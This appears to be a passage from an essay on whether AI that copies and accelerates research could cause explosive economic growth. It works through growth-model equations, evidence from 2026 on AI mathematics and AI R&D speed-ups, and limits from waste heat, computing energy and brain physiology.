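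Copying makes the size of the upper tail of the ability distribution much less important. If a one-in-a-million researcher could be copied, getting more like her would not require raising the population's average ability. But a thousand copies would share the same training and blind spots, and they would have to specialise before they could add much to each other's work.

A follow-up essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, replaces the machine with detailed simulations of people on computers. These could run perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. A digital person with a hard problem could make hundreds of temporary copies of themselves, have each try a different approach, and copy only the most successful one. Digital people would have no bodies, but Karnofsky thinks this matters little, because robots could in principle do all the mining and manufacturing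 needed to build more computers.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of copies of a model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei expected this to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That tenfold speed-up is far less than the number of geniuses suggests, because experiments and human institutions would slow their work.

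Karnofsky gives a numerical example of how copying affects growth. It starts with 100 people who each produce one unit of output a year. Making one more duplicate takes 10 units, and 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. The table continues the example for 20 years, with the number of ideas rising in proportion to the number of people. Karnofsky assumes that ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), but two of the rows use Jones's value of 3 instead.

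| Output as a multiple of its starting level | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas but no duplicates, β = 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Duplicates but no new ideas | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Both, β = 3 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 13 | 45 |
| Both, β = 0 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 158 | 33 trillion |

Growth slows with ideas alone and stays at 10% a year with duplicates alone. With both, it speeds up from 15.5% in the first year to 30.5% in the twentieth, even when ideas get harder to find. The last row is absurd, but it shows how strongly the result depends on β. The example also leaves out land, energy and anything else that could run short.

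### When growth accelerates and when it fades

Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if it becomes more plentiful when output rises. Machines are accumulable because people can save part of their output and use it to build more. Labour was accumulable too, until the demographic transition. AI that could replace workers would make labour accumulable again, since people could then buy it as they buy machines.

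To see when this makes growth accelerate, let M be the stock of machines, including the computers that run artificial workers and researchers. Let f be the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can expand, such as land and any work that only people can do. Jones's production function becomes:

Y = A^σ M^(1−f)

If people spend a fixed share s of output on new machines and machines never wear out, then:

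growth rate of M = sY/M = s A^σ M^(−f)

Better technology raises this rate, while the scarcity of everything else lowers it. Research effort now grows with the number of machines, and in Jones's model technology eventually rises in proportion to R^(λ/β). Substituting M for R gives:

growth rate of M ∝ M^(γ−f), where γ = λσ/β

Growth accelerates if γ is greater than f, because each doubling of machines takes less time than the last, and slows if γ is less than f, because each doubling takes longer. The same comparison determines whether a more crowded Earth would be richer per person, but here the number of workers doesn't depend on how many children people want.

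The table shows how much each doubling of machines multiplies their growth rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which give a γ of about 0.31 when σ = 1. The other column uses 0.6, the value that Ekerdt and Wu's results imply.

| Share of income going to fixed inputs (f) | γ = 0.31 | γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| 30% | 1.01 | 1.23 |
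| 60% | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Workers earn roughly 60% of income in rich countries. If AI did all the research but none of the other work, f would stay near 60%. Growth would then fade with the lower γ and only hold steady with the higher one. Automating research alone is therefore probably not enough, and AI would also have to take over much of the ordinary work of making and delivering things. Davidson similarly concludes from a range of published models that explosive growth would need rapid automation of a very wide range of tasks.

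Steady exponential growth requires γ to equal f exactly. Davidson finds that most endogenous growth theories, which explain technical progress within the model, rely on a similar coincidence, and takes this as a reason to doubt that growth will continue at its 20th-century rate. Without AI, economic growth should decline as population growth slows.

The formula also assumes that f stays constant. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, f rises as machines multiply, so growth could accelerate for a while and then fade once f exceeds γ. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, one essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth, and automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily. Davidson replies that people might reorganise production to avoid such tasks, and that even a temporary speed-up could be large.

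Davidson estimates that explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, has a more than 10% chance of happening this century. This estimate is the product of two others: a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of over a third that explosive growth follows if it does. Economists have been more doubtful. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the only past growth mentioned in the survey was from the 20th century, and there was no mention of AI.

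### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, concentrates on technology. It estimates that AI's research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Each year, more efficient models let the same chips run 10 times as many copies, and additional chips multiply that by 2.5. AI's faster growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little of it, but once AI matched all human researchers, the total would start to grow at close to AI's rate.

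With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, growth of 4% a year in research effort makes technology improve by 1.25% a year. To improve ten times as fast, the world would first need 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5 times, as much research effort, to overcome duplicated work. Effort would then have to grow by 40% a year as ideas got harder to find. Over a decade this comes to:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

At 25-fold growth a year, AI would supply that increase two years after matching human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a conservative case in which growth slows to fivefold a year. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold in a decade, and technology improves about 50-fold, an improvement that would take more than 300 years at the usual rate.

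These numbers depend on the assumption that thinking can replace everything else research needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version in which laboratories and physical work stay fixed, but they set the elasticity of substitution between thinking and these inputs to 1, which means enough thinking can always make up for the shortage. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra thinking could make technology improve at most about 2.5 times as fast until somebody built more laboratories.

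They reply that AI could plan experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Overall progress also depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. But they admit in a footnote that a field that becomes vastly more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. A century of progress in mathematics would then add much less to output than a century of progress in every field.

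AI research might speed itself up even without more chips. Let S be the efficiency of the software, so that the same chips run S times as many artificial researchers. If they all work on better software, research effort is proportional to S, and Jones's equation gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Here λ and β describe software research, not the whole economy. Improvement accelerates if λ is greater than β and dies out if it is smaller. For example, if the first artificial researchers double the performance of the next generation, the second generation adds 50%, the third 25%, and so on, the total improvement never reaches fivefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this case to the first successful plain-paper photocopier, in 1959, which must have helped Xerox's engineers design the next one, but not enough to make photocopiers improve at an accelerating rate. They estimate from past efficiency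 gains in several kinds of software that the chance of self-sustaining improvement is about even.

Their example of automated factories is more relevant to ordinary output. Suppose a factory working at full capacity can build a copy of itself in two years, and factories devote 75% of their capacity to this. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or 32% a year, which is just above Davidson's threshold. The calculation leaves out permit delays, and it describes physical production, which could grow faster than GDP.

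### Reasons to expect less

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have reviewed the objections most thoroughly, examining nine of them in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but were unsure about regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation. They concluded that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly cause explosive growth, but that high confidence in this was unjustified.

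A more basic objection is that mental ability is only one of many tools. Human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, yet people can do far more, mainly because they have inherited better tools and more knowledge. Most of today's tools depend on other tools. If the engines and telephones of 1950 had suddenly vanished, the economy would have shrunk however clever people were. On this view, machines have long been overtaking people at one task after another, and growth will continue much as before when machines overtake people at the last mental task.

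This is a good argument against treating intelligence as the only bottleneck. It is weaker as a forecast, because the number of people also grew more than a thousandfold over those 20,000 years. Kremer's model explains the same history as the result of more minds producing better tools. In the equations above, the objection means that f is large or that the elasticity is low, and we can't establish either from brain sizes.

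In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its methods improve quickly, because people and organisations change slowly. They also warn that test scores can overstate how useful AI is at work. For example, a model that passes the bar exam may still be unable to do most of what lawyers do.

Davidson answered a version of this objection in 2021, arguing that the rewards for removing obstacles would be huge and that one country willing to do it would be enough. China's economy grew by 9.5% a year for four decades, so explosive growth of 30% a year would be only about three times as fast. But China was catching up, using methods that other countries had already tested. An economy growing at 30% a year with new technology would have to find out for itself what works.

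### Cheap proofs

Of all fields, mathematics comes closest to having thinking as its only input. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, and in October 2026 it released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Its very rough estimate is that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per result, including failures, was about $1,000 to $11,000. The upper figure is around a month's pay for an American mathematician.

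The model also took on hard problems. According to Leech and colleagues, the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest, and at least three results are at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the blogger djbinder (2026), reports that AI models and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A few dozen or a few hundred additional geniuses could hardly have done more in that time.

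In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. He still expects some uses to come, because advances in mathematics eventually lead to advances in science and technology. He thinks mathematicians could do many new things with the new ideas if they understood them all. But they would first have to read 372 papers, unless they left the understanding to AI as well.

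AI research has also sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks faster than between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at a factor of about 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

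*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

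A twofold speed-up does not show that the process can sustain itself, because AI companies have been adding chips all along. If the process were self-sustaining, progress would keep accelerating even on a fixed number of chips.

A large gain in programming can also lead to a smaller gain in research, because programming is only part of a researcher's job. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), in a METR note, calculates that if the code was of the same quality, each researcher's total output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

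People are finding more security flaws in software, and AI is credited with much of the increase in some projects. But METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that the number of flaws attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly. It also finds that mathematics paper submissions have doubled in some areas in under a year, though nobody has a good way to measure the value of the additional papers.

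### Output in 2026

None of this is clearly visible in economic output yet. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because American companies import most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%. These figures measure the effect of more spending, not of better technology. Furman thinks AI has started to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

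Other economists have found even less. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on productivity was small, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for either hours worked or how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

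In an interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng 2026), Furman divides companies into three groups. Most use AI little or not at all. Some have become less productive for now, because they have hired people to work out how to use it and have gained little so far. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. These differences fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since all of these firms can buy much the same models.

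GDP also misses some of what AI produces. RAND notes that GDP largely ignores free services, including chatbots, and can understate improvements in quality. A proof that a company posts online for free adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses it to make something. These gaps could hide a modest gain, but people would notice if a country's real output were growing by 30% a year.

Slow output growth is weaker evidence against the theory of research than it seems. Suppose AI had doubled the whole world's research effort at the end of 2025. If technology had previously been improving by 1% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, output would now be only about 1% higher than without the doubling. Economists could easily miss that among normal yearly fluctuations. In most fields, AI has probably increased research effort by much less. For example, if it saved a scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week, and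 the scientist spent them all on more research, the increase would be only about a fifth.

The figures are evidence that abundant thinking would not raise output quickly by itself. Mathematics could advance so far within months because thinking was almost its only bottleneck. Most of the economy has many others, so f is still large. Whether growth accelerates depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining work, and solving more open problems is poor evidence of that speed.

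Companies are already spending a substantial share of output on artificial minds, which is one part of the loop. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. By coincidence, this is almost the same share of output that Sweden spent on research in Shulman's estimate. Investors are paying for much of the buildout in the hope of future income. In July 2026, Google's parent company Alphabet reported negative free cash flow, meaning that it was investing more than its operations brought in. The loop can sustain itself only if data centres eventually raise output enough to pay for the next ones.

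Furman expects AI to help raise growth in output per hour from 1.5% to around 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After 30 years, the extra percentage point would make output per hour 34% higher than without it. At Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, total output would rise by nearly that much in one year.

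## Waste heat and the energy cost of thinking

Data centres, laboratories and human bodies all take in energy and give it off as heat. A car's motion, for example, ends up warming its brakes, its tyres and the air. A more efficient machine uses less energy for the same job, but nearly all of that energy still turns into heat. People who doubt that output could grow many times over often point to this waste heat, because a planet can only get rid of so much of it without becoming too hot to live on.

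Heat can leave the Earth only as radiation, mostly infrared light, because air and water can move it around the planet but not into space. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. If people release extra heat, the Earth warms until it radiates that much more.

### How much warming extra heat causes

The sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere carries about 174,000 terawatts (trillion watts). The Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the other 121,500 terawatts, or about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Suppose human activity adds heat equal to a share x of this absorbed sunlight. Outgoing radiation then has to rise by a factor of 1 + x, so temperature rises by the fourth root of that factor:

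new surface temperature = 288 × (1 + x)^(1/4)

The 288 is today's average surface temperature in kelvins (15°C). When x is small, the warming is about 288x/4, or 72x, degrees. Extra heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by 0.7 degrees, and heat equal to 100% would warm it by 54 degrees.

Balbi and Lingam (2024) derive the same formula in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. It assumes that the atmosphere keeps trapping the same share of heat as today, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 extra watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms the Earth by about 3 degrees. At that rate, waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre, would cause about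 1.8 degrees of warming, two and a half times what the formula gives.

For larger amounts of heat, the formula greatly underestimates warming. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which 10% to 21% more sunlight causes a runaway greenhouse effect and the surface reaches roughly the boiling point of water. The formula gives only 7 to 14 degrees of warming for the same increase.

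| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Terawatts | Multiple of today's energy use | Warming without feedbacks (degrees) | Warming with feedbacks (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017% | 20 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5% | 610 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1,215 | 60 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 6,075 | 300 | 3.5 | about 9 |
| 10% | 12,150 | 600 | 7 | runaway in some models |
| 100% | 121,500 | 6,000 | 54 | runaway |

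The first row shows the present, when people use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases they have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times as much. But waste heat already matters in dense cities, and *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that this heat will warm whole continents by 0.4 to 0.9 degrees by 2100.

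### Why the source of the energy matters

Coal, uranium and fusion fuel would keep their energy locked up if people left them alone, so all the heat from using them is new. A solar panel on the ground mostly catches light that would have warmed the ground anyway. Its electricity may run a refrigerator in another town, but the same heat appears there instead. The panel adds heat to the planet only if it absorbs light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate this as:

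extra heat = P × (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)

P is the sunlight the panels absorb, A is the share of light that would have gone back to space without them, and A_s is the share the panels reflect. If A is 0.3, the planet's average, and the panels are perfectly black, the extra heat is 30% of P. If the panels reflect as much as the ground did, there is no extra heat.

The advantage over fusion is smaller than this suggests, because panels turn only part of the light into electricity. A black panel with an efficiency of 20% absorbs five watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity. If the surface below would have reflected 30% of that light, which is the planet's average, the panel adds 1.5 watts of heat. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts. But clouds account for much of the planet's average, and panels over dark ground or water add far less heat. Doubling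 a panel's efficiency also halves the extra heat. Wind and hydroelectric power add almost nothing, because moving air and falling water turn into heat through friction with or without a turbine.

Physicist Tom Murphy's blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011) estimates that covering all the world's land with 20% efficient solar panels would supply about 7,000 terawatts, or 350 times today's energy use. If the panels absorbed 10 percentage points more of the incoming light than the land beneath them, the extra heat would equal 2.8% of the sunlight Earth absorbs and warm the planet by 2 degrees, before counting climate feedbacks. Fusion plants supplying the same electricity would add heat equal to 14% of absorbed sunlight, enough to cause a runaway greenhouse effect in some models.

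When solar power is collected in space and beamed down, all the energy that arrives is new heat, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Panels on the ground have the advantage of using sunlight that would have reached the Earth anyway. Mirrors in orbit that send extra sunlight to the ground also add new heat.

### How long energy use could keep growing

In 1964 the British physicist John Fremlin worked out how many people could live on Earth if heat were the only limit. Time magazine reported his scenario and thought he was only half joking. In it, a population of 3 billion doubles every 37 years. People first kill off land wildlife and give up meat. Later they farm plankton, warm the poles with orbiting mirrors and make food from waste, including human corpses. The population stops growing at 60 million billion, or 120 people per square metre, living in air-conditioned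 buildings 2,000 storeys high.

Goff notes that Fremlin put this limit 890 years away and counted only the 100 watts each human body gives off, not heat from industry. The bodies alone would produce 12,000 watts per square metre, and the planet's outer surface would have to be at about 400°C to radiate that much. People inside would need heat pumps to stay cool, and the pumps would add more heat. With perfect pumps, the surface would reach about 620°C and glow dull red. Real pumps would make it hotter, which fits Fremlin's description of an orange-red glow.

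Badescu and Cathcart's limit of 300 to 1,700 trillion people is also based on body heat alone. According to Goff, planet-wide heat pumps would raise it to between 1,600 and 4,000 trillion, which would allow only 74 more years of growth at Fremlin's rate. Badescu and Cathcart's figure of 1,300 trillion people at 27°C looks too high unless the greenhouse effect becomes much weaker. With today's greenhouse effect and no feedbacks, the fourth-root formula gives about 215 trillion people at that temperature.

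Murphy applied the same reasoning to energy use. In the United States it had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, but he used a slightly lower rate of 2.3%, which conveniently means a tenfold increase every century. UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits* describes his 2022 update, which starts from 18 terawatts. After 400 years, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water soon afterwards. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy adds that after 1,000 years the Earth's surface would be as hot as the Sun's.

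Murphy's aim was to show that energy use cannot keep growing as it has. He says his calculation is not a prediction, and in his original post he called its assumptions "deeply flawed". Abbot and Malani repeated the calculation using a runaway greenhouse effect as the limit and got about 300 years. If population stopped growing, and income per person and energy efficiency kept rising at their recent rates, energy use would grow by 0.53% a year and would not reach the limit for well over a thousand years.

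Balbi and Lingam use two other thresholds. They take 6 degrees of warming as the point where a collapse of biodiversity becomes plausible. At 42 degrees, the Earth would enter a moist greenhouse state and could lose much of its water. The table shows how many years it would take to reach each threshold, starting from 20 terawatts and using the formula without feedbacks. The last column uses 30% growth, Davidson's threshold for explosive economic growth, and assumes that energy use grows as fast as output.

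| Threshold | Heat needed (terawatts) | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 2.3% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,215 | 413 | 181 | 16 |
| 6 degrees of warming | 10,400 | 629 | 275 | 24 |
| 42 degrees of warming | 88,000 | 843 | 369 | 32 |
| Boiling | 220,000 | 935 | 409 | 35 |

Boiling takes 180 times as much heat as the first threshold, but at 2.3% annual growth it comes only 228 years later. At that rate, cutting the heat from each machine to a tenth would delay boiling by just a century, and blocking all sunlight would delay it by only about 19 years.

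A sunshade is more useful if energy use rises and then levels off. Blocking 5% of absorbed sunlight would offset about 6,000 terawatts of waste heat, keeping the average temperature at today's level. It would also leave less light for crops and solar panels.

### Dates that depend on an economic model

Abbot and Malani also connect the heat limit to the idea production function. They assume that output keeps growing at its historical rate and calculate how much more power the economy would need as ideas get harder to find. The economy reaches the limit in less than 100 years if β is 2.5, and in more than a thousand years if β is 1. If β is 0.9, it never reaches the limit.

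The shortest of these dates is not very believable. In their model, payments for power make up only about 2% of income, so making up for a 1% shortfall in technology would take about 65% more power. Nobody would pay for that, so growth would slow instead. The model also supports the case for more people, since faster population growth can delay the heat limit when more people find more ways to produce things with less energy.

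Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses Murphy's method and finds that energy use overtakes absorbed sunlight in less than 400 years and that the oceans boil after 414 years. He then supposes that superintelligent AI raises economic growth to 35% a year, and concludes that the oceans would boil about 26 years after its invention. The 26-year figure contains a small error, because Naudé multiplies 35% by 0.9 to get the growth rate of energy use, which should give 31.5%, but then divides by 35%. Dividing by 31.5% gives 30 years.

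The 0.9 figure is a bigger problem. Naudé describes it as the correlation between economic growth and energy growth, but a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how much one rises when the other does. Abbot and Malani found that from 1965 to 2020 output grew by about 3.3% a year and energy use by 2.1%, a ratio of energy growth to output growth of 0.63. At that ratio, Naudé's scenario would take about 42 years. By then output would be far more than a thousand times today's, so even this calculation is compatible with most versions of the claim that more and better minds could produce many times what ours do.

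### Shulman's population and MegaEarth

If each of Shulman's 56 billion people used 10 kilowatts, which is close to what an American uses and about four times today's world average, they would use 560 terawatts in total, or about 0.5% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If all that energy came from fusion, the Earth would warm by 0.3 degrees without feedbacks and about 0.8 with them. The warming would be smaller if the energy came from solar panels on the ground, as Shulman expected. His last step might double energy use along with income, which would double these figures. Heat therefore does not rule out his population, though food and land might well do so.

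*Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (Kümmel, 2024) puts the limit much lower, at a "heat barrier" of about 300 terawatts. Above that, waste heat would probably change the climate even without greenhouse gases. Shulman's population would use almost twice as much. But 300 terawatts is 0.6 watts per square metre, less than a quarter of what greenhouse gases trap today. Waste heat would become a climate problem at Kümmel's barrier, but people could survive well above it.

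Marchetti's trillion people, at 10 kilowatts each, would use 10,000 terawatts, or 8% of absorbed sunlight. The formula gives almost 6 degrees of warming, and feedbacks could more than double that or bring the Earth close to a runaway greenhouse effect. Such a world would need some way to reflect more sunlight.

Bostrom's MegaEarth is impossible on a planet of Earth's size. At 100 watts each, the bodies of 7,000 trillion people would give off 700,000 terawatts, almost six times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would heat the surface to about 190°C, even with no other energy use. If they used as much energy per person as people do today, keeping warming to 0.7°C would take a planet with 14,000 times the Earth's surface area and a radius larger than the Sun's.

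MegaEarth was only a thought experiment. If computers could run minds as efficiently as brains do, its 700,000 Newtons and Einsteins would use 14 megawatts, about as much as one large offshore wind turbine produces at full power. Almost all of MegaEarth's heat comes from the rest of its population, which has to be so large because such geniuses are born rarely and by chance.

### Sixty trillion minds

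A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of what the whole body uses. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman asks what would happen if computers matched the brain both in ability and in energy use. At 20 watts a mind, heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would be enough for:

1.2 × 10^15 / 20 = 60 trillion minds

That is about 7,000 for every person alive. The world now has fewer than 10 million researchers, so even 124 times as many would need 25 gigawatts, or one fifty-thousandth of the budget.

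Shulman allows for far more. He imagines people harvesting 5% or 10% of incoming sunlight, which would give each person about a million watts. That could run 50,000 artificial minds per person, or 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body. Today's population would use about 8,000 terawatts in total, more than Murphy's panels would produce if they covered all the land. Panels twice as efficient would still take up well over half of the land, though people could also put them on the oceans. The extra heat might be tolerable if most of this power came from sunlight that the ground already absorbs. If the power came from fusion, the extra heat would equal nearly 7% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, before counting losses at the power plants.

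Today's computers are less energy-efficient than brains. Shulman thinks an H100, an Nvidia chip, may do about as much computing as a human brain. The chip uses up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, and needs more for cooling and networking. However, a chip that runs as many operations as a brain is not necessarily as clever as a person, and a good program might need fewer operations than a brain does.

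The International Energy Agency found that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The table shows how many minds that much power could run if data centres did nothing else.

| Power per mind | Minds on data centres' 2025 power | Minds on 1% of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilowatts (a person with a rich country's energy use) | 5.5 million | 120 billion |
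| 700 watts (one H100) | 79 million | 1.7 trillion |
| 100 watts (a human body) | 550 million | 12 trillion |
| 20 watts (a human brain) | 2.8 billion | 60 trillion |

Data centres already draw enough power to run 280 times as many minds as there are researchers, if each mind were as efficient as a human brain. Their power use would have to double more than 14 times to reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Waste heat is therefore a distant limit on artificial research, although a local shortage of electricity can delay a data centre much sooner.

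The first row is the fairest comparison for a human researcher, who needs a house, a car and an office as well as a brain. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each mathematical result cost OpenAI $1,000 to $11,000, including failed attempts. If an hour on an H100 costs about $2, the chips used between 350 and 3,900 kilowatt-hours per result. A person using 10 kilowatts uses 7,300 kilowatt-hours in a month. Even with inefficient chips, an artificial mathematician may already warm the planet less than a human one for the same result.

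### The least energy a thought could take

Computing has a theoretical minimum energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. A bit of memory can hold a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow disorder simply to disappear, so the computer has to pass it on to its surroundings as heat. The smallest possible amount is:

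E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. A computer running at this limit on 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits every second.

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 simple calculations a second, so each takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But a single calculation may erase many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses 240,000 times the minimum, and a brain doing the same amount of computing on 20 watts would use about 7,000 times. These ratios are uncertain because nobody knows how many calculations a brain performs, but they leave room for computers far more efficient than brains.

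Naudé points out that efficiency cannot improve forever, so if the number of operations doubles every two years, energy use must eventually rise too. This holds for any computer that keeps erasing bits, but a 240,000-fold improvement in efficiency would allow 36 years of such doubling on the same power. In principle, a computer could get below Landauer's limit by running reversible calculations, which rarely require it to erase bits. Nobody has built a large computer that works this way.

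A simulated person who thinks 1,000 times as fast, with the same energy per thought, uses 20 kilowatts instead of 20 watts. The energy budget that supports 60 trillion minds at normal speed would therefore support 60 billion at 1,000 times that speed, and the world would get the same amount of thinking per year either way. But running a chip faster usually takes more energy per calculation, so the fast minds would probably get less done in total.

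### Larger and faster brains

Enhancing people would add very little heat, about 1 terawatt if all of Shulman's 56 billion people had brains that used twice as much energy. But other physical limits apply inside the skull, and Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes what goes wrong when brains get larger or their cells get smaller.

A larger brain can hold more nerve cells, or neurons, but signals have farther to travel. An elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's, and signals take over 100 times as long to cross it. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, can be thicker to make up for the distance, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40% faster. Thicker axons also take up more space, which pushes other parts of the brain farther apart. In larger brains, wiring fills a larger share of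 the volume.

The human brain makes up 2% of body weight but already uses 20% of the energy the body needs at rest, and in newborns the figure is 65%. Communication between neurons takes four fifths of the energy used by the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that primates fit more neurons into the same space than rodents do because most primate neurons stay small as brains get larger across species. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms.

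Making neurons smaller still would bring them closer together but also make them unreliable. Axons carry signals by opening protein gates called ion channels, and heat vibrations sometimes open a channel at random. A thick axon has enough channels that one stray opening does not matter, but in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

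Simon Laughlin, who helped calculate this limit, expects diminishing returns rather than a hard ceiling on what brains can do. Embryo selection might still achieve a good deal, because people already differ greatly in ability with brains of much the same design, and selection would make the existing advantages more common. Some of the difference may come from better wiring. Scientific American describes two small imaging studies in which people with more direct connections between brain areas did better on tests of IQ or working memory. The physical limits are a stronger objection to the idea that each enhanced generation could improve on the last without end.

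Computer chips face similar trade-offs between size, noise and energy, and a single misplaced atom can make a very small transistor fail. But engineers can change materials or start again with a new design, while evolution has to build on existing brains. Computers also avoid the limit that the birth canal places on brain size, and signals in their cables travel about a million times as fast as in most nerves.

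### Moving energy use off the Earth

Shulman expects the heat limit to push computing into space, where there is no biosphere to overheat and far more sunlight, since only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Ideas could be sent back with almost no added heat. For example, a million artificial researchers in orbit could design a drug and transmit the instructions to a factory on Earth. Abbot and Malani likewise note that people could move power generation or industry to space without moving there themselves.

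For this to work, the machines have to use the power where they collect it. Kümmel hopes that space industry can overcome the limits to growth, and describes the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for orbiting colonies and solar power satellites, which his supporters wanted to build in the 1970s. The colonies would keep their heat away from the Earth. Power beamed down from the satellites could replace fossil fuels without adding greenhouse gases, but it would not raise the heat limit.

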